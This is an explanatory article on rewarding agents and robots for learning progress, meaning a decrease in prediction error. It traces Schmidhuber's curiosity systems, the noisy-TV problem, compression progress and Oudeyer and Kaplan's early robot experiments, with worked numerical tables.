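# Learning progress as a reward signal: rewarding agents and robots for improvement in prediction

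## What does it mean to reward an agent for learning?

Learning progress is the decrease over time in a learner's error on some kind of situation or task. An artificial agent or robot rewarded for learning progress computes its own reward in proportion to that decrease, so it earns reward while its predictions are improving and none once they stop improving. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a reward for machines that build predictive models of their surroundings. From 2003 on, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan adapted it for robots meant to develop abilities in stages, as infants do. The idea is part of research on artificial curiosity, or intrinsic motivation, which concerns what should drive a machine to explore without a task to direct it. Rewards for novelty and for surprise are simpler alternatives, and much of the case for learning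 progress rests on situations in which they fail.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which an agent learns to act through trial and error. At each time step the agent finds itself in some state (roughly, where it is and what surrounds it), takes an action, and receives a number, the reward, together with a new state. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. Learning consists in changing the policy so that more reward comes in over time. Because rewards arrive at different moments, the usual quantity to maximize is a discounted sum, the return:

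G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes rewards count for less the later they come. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. This would handicap a curious agent, which may have to cross a room, learning nothing on the way, to reach something it can learn about.

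In most applications the reward comes from a task, such as points in a game or +1 at the exit of a maze. This extrinsic reward works poorly when it is rare. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) placed an agent in a simulated maze of nine rooms, with a single reward in the room furthest from the start. Agents that had only this reward did not reach the goal in any trial, so they never received a reward to learn from. Agents that also had a second reward, which they computed themselves, typically learned to reach the goal every time.

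An intrinsic reward is one that the agent computes from its own learning or experience. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, write the usual combination of extrinsic reward rᵉ and intrinsic reward rⁱ as r = rᵉ + β·rⁱ, where the weight β sets how much exploration counts relative to the task. If rᵉ is always zero, the agent only explores.

Many intrinsic rewards also need a world model (or predictor), which predicts what the agent will sense next from what it senses now and what it does. The prediction error is the gap between the prediction and what happened, often measured as a squared difference. After each prediction, the world model adjusts to reduce this error. The agent therefore contains two learners, one that improves the model and one that improves the policy, and the intrinsic reward determines how they interact. If the reward is the prediction error, they work against each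 other, because the policy learns to seek out places where the model predicts badly, and the model then improves in those places.

### Red boxes and blue boxes

*Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (Schmidhuber, 2010) gives an example that clearly distinguishes the candidate rewards. An agent lives among red and blue boxes. Each red box contains a geometric pattern that is new to the agent and easy to learn. Each blue box produces white noise, like the flicker on an untuned television, in which no part of the picture helps to predict any other.

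Suppose the agent can look into a box any number of times, and the world model makes one prediction and one correction per look. The numbers below are invented. The novelty reward follows a standard formula, 1/N on the Nth visit to the same place.

| Look | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty, box of either colour | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 2.59 |
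| Prediction error, red box | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Prediction error, blue box | 8 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 56 |
| Decrease in error, red box | – | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Decrease in error, blue box | – | 1 | −2 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 0 |

A novelty reward gives the agent 1 for looking into an unopened box and half that for a second look, so the agent looks into each box once and moves on, whatever its colour. If there are as many blue boxes as red, half its looks go to noise, and it leaves every red box after a single correction, with most of the pattern still unlearned. The problem is worse if the agent counts images instead of boxes, because every frame of white noise is an image it has never seen before. N then stays at 1, and a blue box gives the full reward for ever. Hou and colleagues make the general point that novelty rewards, like error rewards, increasingly follow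 the noise as it grows stronger.

When the reward is prediction error, the best policy is to open one blue box and keep looking at it, even though the world model learns nothing from its noise. A red box gives rewards of 6, 4 and 2, then nothing, while a blue box gives about 8 on every look. Even opening a new red box at every step would total only 42 over seven looks, compared with about 56 from the blue box.

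Now let the reward for each look be the previous error in that box minus the current one. A red box gives a reward of 2 on the second, third and fourth looks, then nothing more, because the model has learned the pattern. In a blue box, small gains and losses cancel out. The agent does best by looking into a red box four times, for a total of 6, and then moving to a red box it has not opened. This strategy earns an average of 1.5 per look, compared with zero for the blue boxes.

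Schmidhuber used the example to show that an agent can learn from past progress where to go next, even though progress in any one box soon ends. The agent can learn the policy "open the next unopened red box" because what it learns about colour from the boxes it has opened also applies to those it hasn't. Without such a clue, for example if all the boxes were grey, it would have to sample each box to tell whether it held a pattern or noise, and so would spend part of its time on noise.

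### Error that learning removes, and error that it leaves

On the first look the two boxes produce similar errors, 6 and 8. The model lacks data about the red box, and more data would remove this uncertainty, so it is called reducible (or epistemic). The blue box's outcome is random, which makes the uncertainty irreducible (or aleatoric) however much data the model gets. A single prediction error is not enough to tell which kind of uncertainty produced it.

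A little algebra shows why taking a difference helps. Hou and colleagues write the next observation o as a part g that the agent could in principle predict, plus random noise. Let the noise average zero, with variance σ², and let f be the model's prediction. Then the expected squared error is

E[(o − f)²] = (g − f)² + σ²

Learning moves f towards g, so the first term shrinks. The second does not move. A reward for error pays for both terms, and in the long run only for σ², since that is all that remains. A reward for progress subtracts the error after learning from the error before it, and σ² drops out:

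(g − f_before)² − (g − f_after)²

This holds on average but not on every look, as the ones and minus twos in the blue box show. It also assumes the noise is equally strong before and after.

An agent rewarded for prediction error stays with a source of pure randomness because its error there never falls. This is called the noisy-TV problem. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) gives two examples of such sources, a television showing white noise and a coin flip. Burda and colleagues define their reward as −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to what then happened. They note that under a perfect model the expected reward equals the entropy of the event, a measure of its randomness. A perfect model of a fair coin gives each side a probability of one half, so the agent keeps receiving one bit per toss even though it has nothing left to learn about the coin.

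Schmidhuber had described this trap in 1991, though without the television example, as a fault of his own earlier system, which rewarded its controller for prediction errors. Burda and colleagues tested it by putting a television in their nine-room maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. The same researchers had seen no such effect in their experiments on video games, where the next frame usually follows from the last. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, also grant that error is an efficient guide when the thing to be learned is learnable and deterministic and any noise is the same everywhere. So the noisy TV is an objection to error reward in worlds with strong local randomness, and it has little force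 elsewhere. In 2025, Hou and colleagues still counted robust exploration in such noisy worlds as an open problem.

Prediction error can stay high for reasons other than true randomness. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* separates several causes: too few examples, a random outcome, missing information or a model too limited for the problem, and a training process that fails to find the best model available. Error is a sensible guide to exploration only when it comes from a shortage of examples. Oudeyer and colleagues give an example of missing information. A robot rewarded for error might keep running fast into a wall because it cannot predict how it will bounce. The bounce obeys classical mechanics, but to predict it the robot would need perfect knowledge of the physical properties of its own body and of the wall. The bounce is therefore effectively random to that robot, and the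 collisions may break something. Rewarding the reduction in error works better here too, because the reduction is zero when the model has stopped improving, whether the cause is chance or the model's own limits. What can be learned depends on the learner, so a robot with better sensors might steadily improve its predictions of the same bounce.

### The claim, and the robots it was meant for

Learning progress is attractive as a reward because it should vanish both for what the agent has mastered and for what it cannot learn. Schmidhuber illustrates this with an agent that sits in the dark, where every prediction comes true, and an agent in front of a screen of white noise, where almost none does. Neither agent's model can improve, so neither receives a reward, and a policy that maximizes the reward will leave both places. The dark room also counts against rewarding low error, because an agent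 rewarded that way would do best to stay there.

Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes (2016) apply the claim to infants in *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning*. They argue that a baby should take more interest in how its arm commands move its hand across its field of view, which is hard at first but learnable, than in whether the walls will move (too easy) or what colour the next car outside the window will be (new each time, and unlearnable). They also predict the order in which an agent that follows learning progress should take up four activities, one trivial, one hopeless, and two learnable at different speeds. It should skip the trivial and the hopeless, work on the quick one until its error levels off, and then turn to the slow one, perhaps helped by what it has just learned. The agent would then be following a curriculum that nobody had written. This prediction is deduced from idealized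 learning curves, and experiments are needed to show whether real robots and children behave that way.

Psychologists had proposed similar ideas in looser terms. Daniel Berlyne suggested around 1960 that the most rewarding situations have an intermediate level of novelty, between the familiar and the completely new. Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's theory of flow holds that people find most reward in activities that demand skills just above their current level. Neither idea can be programmed directly into a machine because, as Oudeyer and colleagues object, "intermediate" has to be defined on some scale, and the choice of scale is rather arbitrary. Intermediate novelty also doesn't guarantee that there is anything to learn. A box of faint noise that produced an error of 3 at every look would always count as intermediate, even though the agent could never improve its predictions. Learning progress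 needs no such scale, because the agent compares its error with its own earlier error. A preference for things of medium difficulty follows as a by-product.

Interest in this kind of reward was strongest in developmental robotics, the field that tries to build robots that keep learning throughout their lives, as children do. Schmidhuber (2006), in *Developmental Robotics, Optimal Artificial Curiosity, Creativity, Music, and the Fine Arts*, describes the aim as a robot that pursues rewards set from outside but also experiments to learn how its world works. Engineers usually taught a robot a difficult task by designing a series of easier versions by hand, along with a reward function for that task. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner thought this impractical for a robot that should one day do thousands of things, both because of the labour and because engineers are poor judges of what a robot will find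 easy. A robot's learning algorithm has its own biases, so a version that looks simpler to a person is often harder for the robot. Infants learn without a planned sequence of tasks, and will ignore the toy an adult has chosen for them in favour of a bunch of keys. A robot rewarded for its own progress would not need a designer to order its tasks by difficulty, provided that it could measure that progress.

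Two lines of research tried to measure learning progress. In Schmidhuber's, which began in 1991, the reward depends on changes in the estimated reliability of the world model. He first studied how much faster a curious system would learn its environment than one that explored at random. Oudeyer and Kaplan's work led to an algorithm called Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity (IAC), which tracks progress separately in different regions of the robot's experience. They were less interested in speed than in whether a robot left alone with a few objects would move from simple activities to more complex ones.

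## How did Schmidhuber turn improvement in prediction into a reward?

In 1990 Schmidhuber built his first curious system from two neural networks, a controller that chose actions and a world model, and rewarded the controller for the world model's prediction errors. A year later he rewarded decreases in those errors instead, and between 1995 and 2010 he redefined the decrease several times. The definitions differ in what counts as error and in which two errors are compared.

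### Reward for error, and its two defects

Schmidhuber's review *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity* (2019) describes his two networks from 1990, a controller and a world model, as opponents in a minimax game in which the controller gained what the world model lost. The world model had an extra output unit that learned to predict the size of the model's upcoming error, and the controller learned sequences of actions that activated this unit. Once the model had learned to predict a situation, the controller moved on to others, which Schmidhuber called boredom.

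Rewarding prediction error works if a high error means that the model is about to improve. Schmidhuber (2005), in *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements*, calls this an implicit and optimistic assumption of his early work. In 1991 he had named two ways the reward fails. One is the noisy-TV problem, and the other is that the reward cannot put easy lessons before hard ones. If some parts of an environment follow a simple rule and others a complicated one, the model may at first predict both equally badly. To start with the simple rule, the agent needs an estimate of how hard each will be to learn, which the size of the error does not provide. Schmidhuber saw a common cause for both problems, since avoiding either requires a system to learn something about the effects of its own further learning.

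Prediction error still works as a reward in deterministic settings. The 2019 review gives the example of generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and a second classifies each as coming from a given collection or not. An image either belongs to the collection or does not, so the first network cannot gain reward from randomness.

### A second learner that estimates the error

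The system in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* has four modules:

- M, the world model, receives the current sensory input x(t) and the action a(t) and predicts the next input.
- C, the confidence module, receives the same input as M and estimates how unreliable M's prediction is.
- A, the controller, proposes an action.
- Q, the evaluator, estimates how much reward will follow in the long run from a given action in a given situation.

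Schmidhuber listed four quantities that C could learn. In the table, n₂ is how many times M has received this input, n₁ is how many of those times it predicted wrongly, o is M's prediction, and d is what happened.

| | For the prediction as a whole | For each component j of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure | n₁/n₂ | n₁/n₂, with a separate count of failures for each j |
| Expected error | average of ½‖d − o‖² | average of (dⱼ − oⱼ)² |

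Predictions of continuous sensor readings are almost never exactly right, so a variant of the failure count includes only predictions that miss by more than a set tolerance. If C is a neural network, it can learn M's expected error by training on M's actual error at every step. C's learning rate has to be small so that its output reflects many past errors, not just the latest. In the experiments, M predicted a single number and C learned the absolute error.

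All four quantities are high when M is unreliable, so progress shows up as a fall. Let c(t) be C's output for the input at time t, and c′(t) its output for the same input after C has learned from what happened next. The intrinsic reward is

r(t) = c(t) − c′(t)

and the agent maximizes the expected sum of these rewards, discounted by γ. *Computational Curiosity (A Book Draft)* (2015) summarizes the reward as a comparison of errors in situations that follow one another in time, which is also what Oudeyer and Kaplan objected to, although by this definition both of C's outputs are for the same input.

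As a simple example, suppose that C keeps a running average c of M's error for each box in the red-and-blue example, and moves it a tenth of the way towards each new error e. Then c′ = c + 0.1(e − c), and the reward is 0.1(c − e). The reward is positive when M's error is below C's estimate and negative when it is above. In the table, C's estimate starts at 6 for the red box and 8 for the blue one.

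| Look | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M's error, red box | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C's estimate before the look, red box | 6.00 | 6.00 | 5.80 | 5.42 | 4.88 | 4.39 | 3.95 |
| Reward, red box | 0 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| M's error, blue box | 8 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Reward, blue box | 0 | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.00 | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.00 |

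Gains and losses from the noise in the blue box almost cancel, as they should. The red box yields a reward, but late. Although M makes no errors from the fourth look on, the agent keeps receiving reward because C's average is still falling. If C adapted faster, the delay would be shorter, but C would follow the noise more closely. Before discounting, the rewards from any one box add up to C's first estimate minus its last, so no box can yield reward forever. The total therefore depends on C's starting estimate. If C began at 12 for the blue box, the agent would receive about 4 in reward while the estimate fell to 8, although M had learned nothing.

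When future rewards are discounted, the agent also earns more by learning quick patterns before slow ones. Suppose two patterns both start with an error of 6, one falling by 2 per look and the other by 0.5, and for simplicity that C follows the error without delay. With γ = 0.9, learning the quick pattern first earns a total of 8.0, while learning the slow one first earns 5.1. Without discounting, both orders earn 12. Schmidhuber later rejected discounting as a distortion of the real rewards and instead summed them over the agent's whole lifetime. In that version, an agent with enough time for both patterns has no reason to learn the quick one first, unless it helps with the slow one.

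### How the agent learns to seek progress

Almost any reinforcement learning method can maximize this reward. For the 1991 system Schmidhuber chose Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins had introduced two years earlier. It stores an estimate Q(x, a) of the discounted reward that follows from taking action a in situation x. The agent repeats five steps:

1. With a fixed probability it takes the action that A proposes. Otherwise it acts at random.
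2. M predicts the next input, the agent acts, and the next input arrives. M learns from its error, and C learns from it too. The reward is the extrinsic reward, if there is any, plus c(t) − c′(t).
3. Q(x, a) moves towards the reward just received plus the discounted value U of the new situation: Q(x, a) ← (1 − β)Q(x, a) + β[r + γU(new x)], where β is a learning rate.
4. A learns to propose the action with the highest Q in the old situation.
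5. U for the old situation takes on that highest value.

(The formula printed in the 1991 paper subtracts Q(x, a) a second time inside the bracket, which looks like a slip.)

Because of step 3, an action that brings no progress itself gains value if it leads to a situation where M will improve. But the reward disappears as M learns, so Q is always somewhat out of date. Schmidhuber acknowledged in 2010 that the 1991 system had no theoretical guarantee and worked because its world was simple and the agent kept correcting Q from recent experience. Q-learning also assumes that the current input contains everything the agent needs to know, so a robot that has to remember which room it has just left would need a more powerful method.

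The 1991 paper also describes a version in which a network H replaces the confidence module C. H learns to predict how M's output for the current input will change when M learns. The reward is |H|, the absolute value of H's prediction.

Noise cancels out because H learns the average change in M. Suppose M has to predict a coin toss that gives +1 or −1, its output is 0, and each toss moves the output up or down by 0.1. The average change is zero, so H settles near zero and the coin soon yields no reward. If the result is always +1, M's output rises every time, and H predicts a positive change until M has finished learning. The agent has to average the changes before taking the absolute value, because otherwise it would earn 0.1 per toss for as long as it kept tossing. Schmidhuber similarly explains that noise gives M widely varying targets, but these hardly change M in the long run, and the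 network predicting M's changes can learn this. |H| measures systematic change in M, which is progress only if it makes M's predictions more accurate.

### The experiment with 100 states

Reiner Wahnsiedler ran the experiments for the 1991 paper. The agent moved about a two-dimensional world of 100 states, and M had to predict the environment's reactions, some of which were deterministic and some random. M, C, A and Q were neural networks. Schmidhuber compared the curious agent with one that explored at random, and scored both by the sum of M's squared errors on the deterministic reactions, the only ones it could fully learn to predict. This sum fell up to 10 times faster with the curiosity reward. The curious agent soon found the states in which M could still improve and concentrated on them, whereas random search kept returning to states where M could not improve.

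"Up to 10 times" describes the best case, and the conference paper does not report a typical one. It also omits learning curves, the number of runs, the variation between runs and how many of the 100 states were random. The result shows that an agent rewarded for improvement can beat undirected search in a small world. Because the paper does not compare the new reward with the 1990 one, it does not test the argument for the new definition, which was that improvement is a better reward than error.

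For details the paper refers to a technical report from the Technical University of Munich, *Adaptive Confidence and Adaptive Curiosity* (FKI-149-91), which is hard to obtain. cybertronai's *curiosity-three-regions*, a small simulation modelled on the 1991 work, is based on the conference paper's abstract and Schmidhuber's later reviews because its makers could not retrieve the full report. Their agent chooses among a region it can quickly memorize, a region of noise, and a large region that takes long to learn. In a run of 5,000 steps, it made 43% of its visits to the large region, 33% to the noise and 24% to the memorized region. The order was the same in all ten runs.

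Noise gets a high share in this simulation because the program sets negative rewards to zero. The reward is the fall in average error between two successive windows. Without negative values, chance rises in error no longer cancel chance falls, so noise yields a small positive reward on average. Schmidhuber's formula keeps the negative values. The simulation also has no confidence module, so it cannot supply the missing details of the 1991 experiment.

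### Information gain in a random world

Squared error is an awkward measure of learning when outcomes are random. If a fair coin gives 0 or 1, the best single prediction is 0.5, and its squared error is 0.25 on every toss. A learner that has tossed the coin a thousand times knows much more about it than one that has tossed it twice, but their errors per toss barely differ. In *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments*, Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1995) therefore had the world model estimate probabilities and rewarded the agent for changes in those estimates.

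For every pair of state and action, the agent counts its attempts, N, and the number of times Nₖ that state k followed. Its estimate of the probability of k is pₖ = Nₖ/N. One more attempt changes the estimate to p′ₖ, and Storck and his co-authors proposed three ways to measure the change:

- change in probabilities: Σ |p′ₖ − pₖ|
- change in entropy: |Σ p′ₖ ln p′ₖ − Σ pₖ ln pₖ|
- information gain, or KL divergence: Σ p′ₖ ln(p′ₖ/pₖ)

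The sums run over all possible next states, and the agent passes whichever measure it uses to Q-learning as the reward.

Suppose a coin has come up heads in 5 of 10 tosses, and the next toss is heads. The estimated probability of heads moves from 0.5 to 6/11. The change in probabilities, summed over heads and tails, is 0.09, and the information gain is 0.004. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, one more head gives only 0.01 and 0.00005. The agent is therefore drawn to the coin at first, while it is still learning the probabilities, and loses interest as the estimates settle. This happens because each new toss counts for less than the one before, whereas the 1991 system depends on ups and downs cancelling. Storck and colleagues state that all three measures shrink in proportion to 1/N, but information gain falls faster, at about 1/N², as the coin example suggests.

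This system biases the agent towards actions with uncertain results. An action that always leads to the same state earns the agent nothing, even the first time, because the reward is defined as zero when there is no earlier estimate to compare. This bias suits the paper's goal of learning all the transition probabilities of an unknown world, since a deterministic transition needs only one attempt.

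The first test world had 10 states and 10 actions. In states 1 to 9, nine of the actions left the agent where it was and the tenth moved it to the next state. In state 10, every action sent the agent to one of the ten states at random, so almost all the transitions that took long to learn started there. The table gives the total KL divergence between estimated and true probabilities, where lower is better.

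| Attempts | Random search | Reward for change in entropy | Reward for change in probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2.97 | 67.73 | 65.49 |
| 4,096 | 2.74 | 10.57 | 5.30 |
| 8,192 | 3.72 | 4.08 | 3.88 |
| 16,384 | 4.11 | 2.44 | 2.30 |
| 65,536 | 2.03 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| 262,144 | 1.07 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

For about the first 8,000 attempts, the curious agents did worse than random search, and at first much worse. Storck and colleagues explain that the agent takes a while to find out where it can expect to learn something. It also got no reward for a first attempt, which probably made this worse, because it had no incentive to try the 90 state-action pairs that it could have learned in one attempt each. The reward helped only later, and by the end the curious agents' error was a third of random search's.

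The curious agent's advantage over random search grew in a world of the same design with 100 states and 100 actions. Storck and his co-authors counted the attempts each method needed before the entropy of its model reached a given level. A perfect model would have an entropy of 460.5. To reach 170, the curious agent needed 1.1 million attempts and random search needed 3 million. To reach 459, close to the maximum, the curious agent needed 26 million and random search needed 1.6 billion, about 60 times as many.

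These worlds strongly favour a selective explorer, because only one state is worth studying for long and a random walker seldom reaches it. Random search was again the only competitor, and Storck and colleagues call for comparisons with better ones. Their results tables cover the changes in entropy and in probabilities, which worked best, but omit the information gain, even though Schmidhuber's later reviews describe the 1995 reward as a KL divergence. Storck and colleagues did not expect the choice of measure to matter much, and they report that initial experiments supported this. Storck had also tested whether curiosity helps an agent collect extrinsic reward, and found that it helped in one environment and slowed the agent down in another.

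### Two players who bet against each other

In work published between 1997 and 2002, Schmidhuber replaced the measured decrease in error with bets between two competing policies in a single agent. The policies, called the "left brain" and the "right brain", together compose small programs that serve as experiments with a yes-or-no outcome. If they predict different outcomes, they can place a bet, run the program, and transfer the stake from the loser to the winner. *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity* explains that neither policy can profit from an experiment whose result both can predict, and that both stop pursuing results that neither can yet predict. A policy earns reward by correctly predicting a result that its opponent gets wrong, so its predictions are compared with the opponent's rather than with the agent's own earlier error. Each computing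 step also carries a small penalty, so the reward takes into account how much computation the learning requires.

### Progress measured in bits

From 2006 on, Schmidhuber put these systems into one general framework and described progress as compression. Prediction helps compression because an agent can store a sequence of observations as a predictor plus the places where the predictor goes wrong, and a good predictor leaves few such places. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) gives Newton's law of gravity as an example. The law takes only a few symbols, and anyone who knows it can record the paths of falling apples in far fewer bits than before. The saving in bits is the compression progress, and the agent receives it as its reward.

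Let h(t) be the agent's entire history up to time t, with all its observations, actions and rewards, and let L(p, h) be the cost of describing h with model p. The general formula is

r(t+1) = L(p(t), h(t+1)) − L(p(t+1), h(t+1))

The old model p(t) has learned from the history up to time t, and the new model p(t+1) has also learned from the latest observation. Both terms contain the same history, h(t+1), because Schmidhuber insists that both models must describe the same data.

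Suppose an agent leaves a screen of white noise, where its last error was 8, for a dark room, where its first error is 0. If the reward compared these two errors, the agent would earn 8 for moving, although it had learned nothing. The rule avoids this by comparing both models on the same history, including the noise and the darkness, so the move itself earns no reward. The rule also accounts for forgetting, since a neural network may lose part of what it knew when it learns something new. If an update lowers the error on the latest observation by 2 but raises the error on older ones by 5, the reward is −3, whereas a score based on the latest observation alone would be +2.

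The 1991 confidence module, C, only partly follows the rule. Its two outputs concern the same input, but they are estimates of M's error based on M's record at different times. The comparison also leaves out how the update changed M's predictions for other inputs. In 2006 Schmidhuber acknowledged that no implementation had yet scored its model on the whole history, and that all had ignored misleading effects that can arise when a model changes while in use.

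The formula leaves open how to measure the cost L. Schmidhuber sets out three measures:

- Squared error: the sum of ‖prediction − observation‖² over the whole history.
- Description length: the bits needed to write down the model, plus the bits needed to correct its mistakes.
- Description length plus log runtime: the same number of bits, plus the base-2 logarithm of the time that the model takes to reproduce the history.

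An invented example shows why counting errors is not enough. Suppose there are three sequences of 1,000 binary digits, each of which needs 1,000 bits to store uncompressed, and that a simple rule takes 40 bits to write down. The first sequence alternates between 0 and 1, except that 10 digits are wrong. The position of each wrong digit can be given in about 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The second comes from a biased coin that gives 1 nine times out of ten, which an efficient code can store in 0.469 bits per toss. The third comes from a fair coin, and the "model" simply memorizes it.

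| Sequence | Bits before learning | Bits after learning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating, 10 wrong digits | 1,000 | 40 + 100 = 140 | 860 |
| Biased coin | 1,000 | 40 + 469 = 509 | 491 |
| Fair coin, memorized | 1,000 | 40 + 1,000 = 1,040 | −40 |

In the fair-coin case, squared error would wrongly reward the agent for memorizing noise. A model that predicts 0.5 for every digit has a total squared error of 250, and a model that has memorized the sequence has none, so the agent would earn 250. Schmidhuber warns of this danger, known as overfitting. Using description length avoids it because the memorized digits count as part of the model. The biased coin falls between the other two cases. The agent earns a reward once, for learning the bias, and nothing for the remaining randomness.

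The runtime term penalizes models that are short but slow. Halving the runtime counts as much as shortening the model by one bit, so a model that is 10 bits shorter brings no gain if it takes 1,024 times as long to run. Without this term, an agent could earn reward for models it would never have time to use.

Compression also covers regularities that the 1995 counting model would miss. Schmidhuber's example is the digits of π, which look random to a learner that estimates the next digit from the frequencies of earlier ones, although a short program computes them all. An agent whose model can represent that program could greatly compress data that would bore an agent with a weaker model. Schmidhuber (2007), in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity*, extends the argument to people. He suggests that a listener should choose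 a song that is strange enough to contain something new but familiar enough for the listener to learn its pattern quickly. He supports this with qualitative examples, including his own drawings, rather than experiments.

### What a machine can compute

The Kolmogorov complexity of a history is the length of the shortest program that reproduces it. No algorithm can calculate this for arbitrary data. One can find shorter and shorter programs, but in general cannot tell whether the shortest is among them. The reward can still be calculated, because it requires only counting the bits that each of two actual models needs and subtracting. If neither model can express a regularity, it cannot be distinguished from noise, and the agent receives no reward for it.

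Choosing actions optimally is also not achievable in practice. Schmidhuber refers to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which would choose actions optimally under very general assumptions but cannot run on any computer. Schmidhuber's own Gödel machine is computable and rewrites its program whenever it finds a proof that the change will increase its expected reward. He concedes that such designs do not show how best to use a fixed number of operations per second, and that practical systems have to rely on approximations.

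The reward can be computed exactly in simple cases, such as the 2006 paper's example of a linear predictor that the agent refits to its whole history after every observation. If performance is measured by squared error, the reward is never negative, because the new fit is the best one for that history. It is usually slightly positive even when the data are pure noise, because refitting nearly always reduces the error a little on the newly included points.

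For a robot with a long life, computing time is a bigger obstacle than storage. Schmidhuber estimates that a human lifetime lasts about 3 billion seconds and that sensory input arrives at roughly 100,000 bits per second, which comes to some 38 terabytes. But at each step the agent must run both models over everything that has happened so far. This takes about a trillion predictions over a million steps, and a hundred times as many over ten million.

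Schmidhuber's solution is to let the controller keep acting while a second process copies the history, scores the old model on the copy, improves the model, scores the new one on the same copy, and then delivers the reward. Some of this work can happen while the robot "sleeps". The reward may therefore arrive long after the actions that led to it, and the controller has to work out which actions those were. *Driven by Compression Progress* lists among its open problems how to measure progress accurately but with little computation, without frequent tests on the whole history. The systems Schmidhuber had built by 2010 avoided that computation by using only part of the history.

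## How did Oudeyer and Kaplan make a robot measure its own progress?

Kaplan and Oudeyer, then at Sony's computer science laboratory in Paris, first measured progress by comparing a robot's latest prediction error with the one just before. Their 2003 robot earned a reward if the error had fallen. This measure was simple enough to run on board a small robot, but it goes wrong once a robot has more than one kind of thing to do. Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity (IAC), which they presented in 2004, compares errors only within the same kind of situation.

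### A reward for any fall in error

In *Motivational principles for visual know-how development*, Kaplan and Oudeyer used an AIBO, Sony's four-legged robot, and simplified its vision so that it detected only the brightest point in the camera image. At each step the robot sensed four numbers, two for the position of that point and two for the position of its head. It also chose two numbers, which set how far the head turned sideways and up or down. At the start it had no information about how these six numbers were connected.

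Kaplan and Oudeyer defined predictability as P(t) = 1 − e(t), where e(t) is the error in predicting the current sensor readings. The reward was

r(t) = P(t) − P(t−1) if predictability had risen, and 0 otherwise

The robot was therefore rewarded by the amount its error had fallen since the previous step, and it was not penalized when its error rose. It was also rewarded when familiarity (how often it had recently made the same transition) was rising and when stability (how close a sensor reading stayed to its recent average) was high. To choose a movement, the robot simulated several steps ahead for each candidate, added up the expected rewards and took the candidate with the largest sum. Kaplan and Oudeyer (2004) described the idea more generally in *An architecture for self-developing devices*, a patent application that Sony filed in June 2003. There, the reward is proportional to the rate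 of change of a variable that depends on the device's own history.

In a simulation with one light swinging back and forth, the predictability reward alone made the robot explore a growing range of head positions, and its average predictability soon came close to the maximum. The real robot spent ten minutes in an ordinary office. It followed bright spots, and its head oscillated around each one until it came across another. It is hard to judge the progress reward by itself from this run, because the robot also had a reward for keeping the light in a stable position, and in simulation that reward alone had produced tracking.

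A robot that only turns its head has one kind of activity. Suppose instead that a mobile robot has three, with invented values for its prediction error. When it bumps into walls, its error is 0.8 because it cannot predict the bounce. When it stands still, its error is 0.1. When it practises something learnable, its error starts at 0.8 and falls by 0.02 per step.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Total |
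|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, practising | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.68 | |
| Reward, practising | – | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Error, alternating | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | |
| Reward, alternating (2003 rule) | – | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 2.1 |
| Reward, alternating, if rises count as losses | – | 0.7 | −0.7 | 0.7 | −0.7 | 0.7 | −0.7 | 0 |

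One switch from bumping into walls to standing still earns the robot 0.7, as much as 35 steps of real learning, although it has learned nothing about either. Oudeyer and Kaplan concluded in *Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity* that a mobile robot with such a reward would spend its time bumping into walls at random and then stopping to look at them. *The Playground Experiment* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of a robot in front of a television that shows only "snow". The robot opens its eyes, fails to predict the picture, closes them, predicts the darkness perfectly, and earns a reward. The noisy television therefore attracts the robot again, this time because looking away from it reduces the robot's prediction error.

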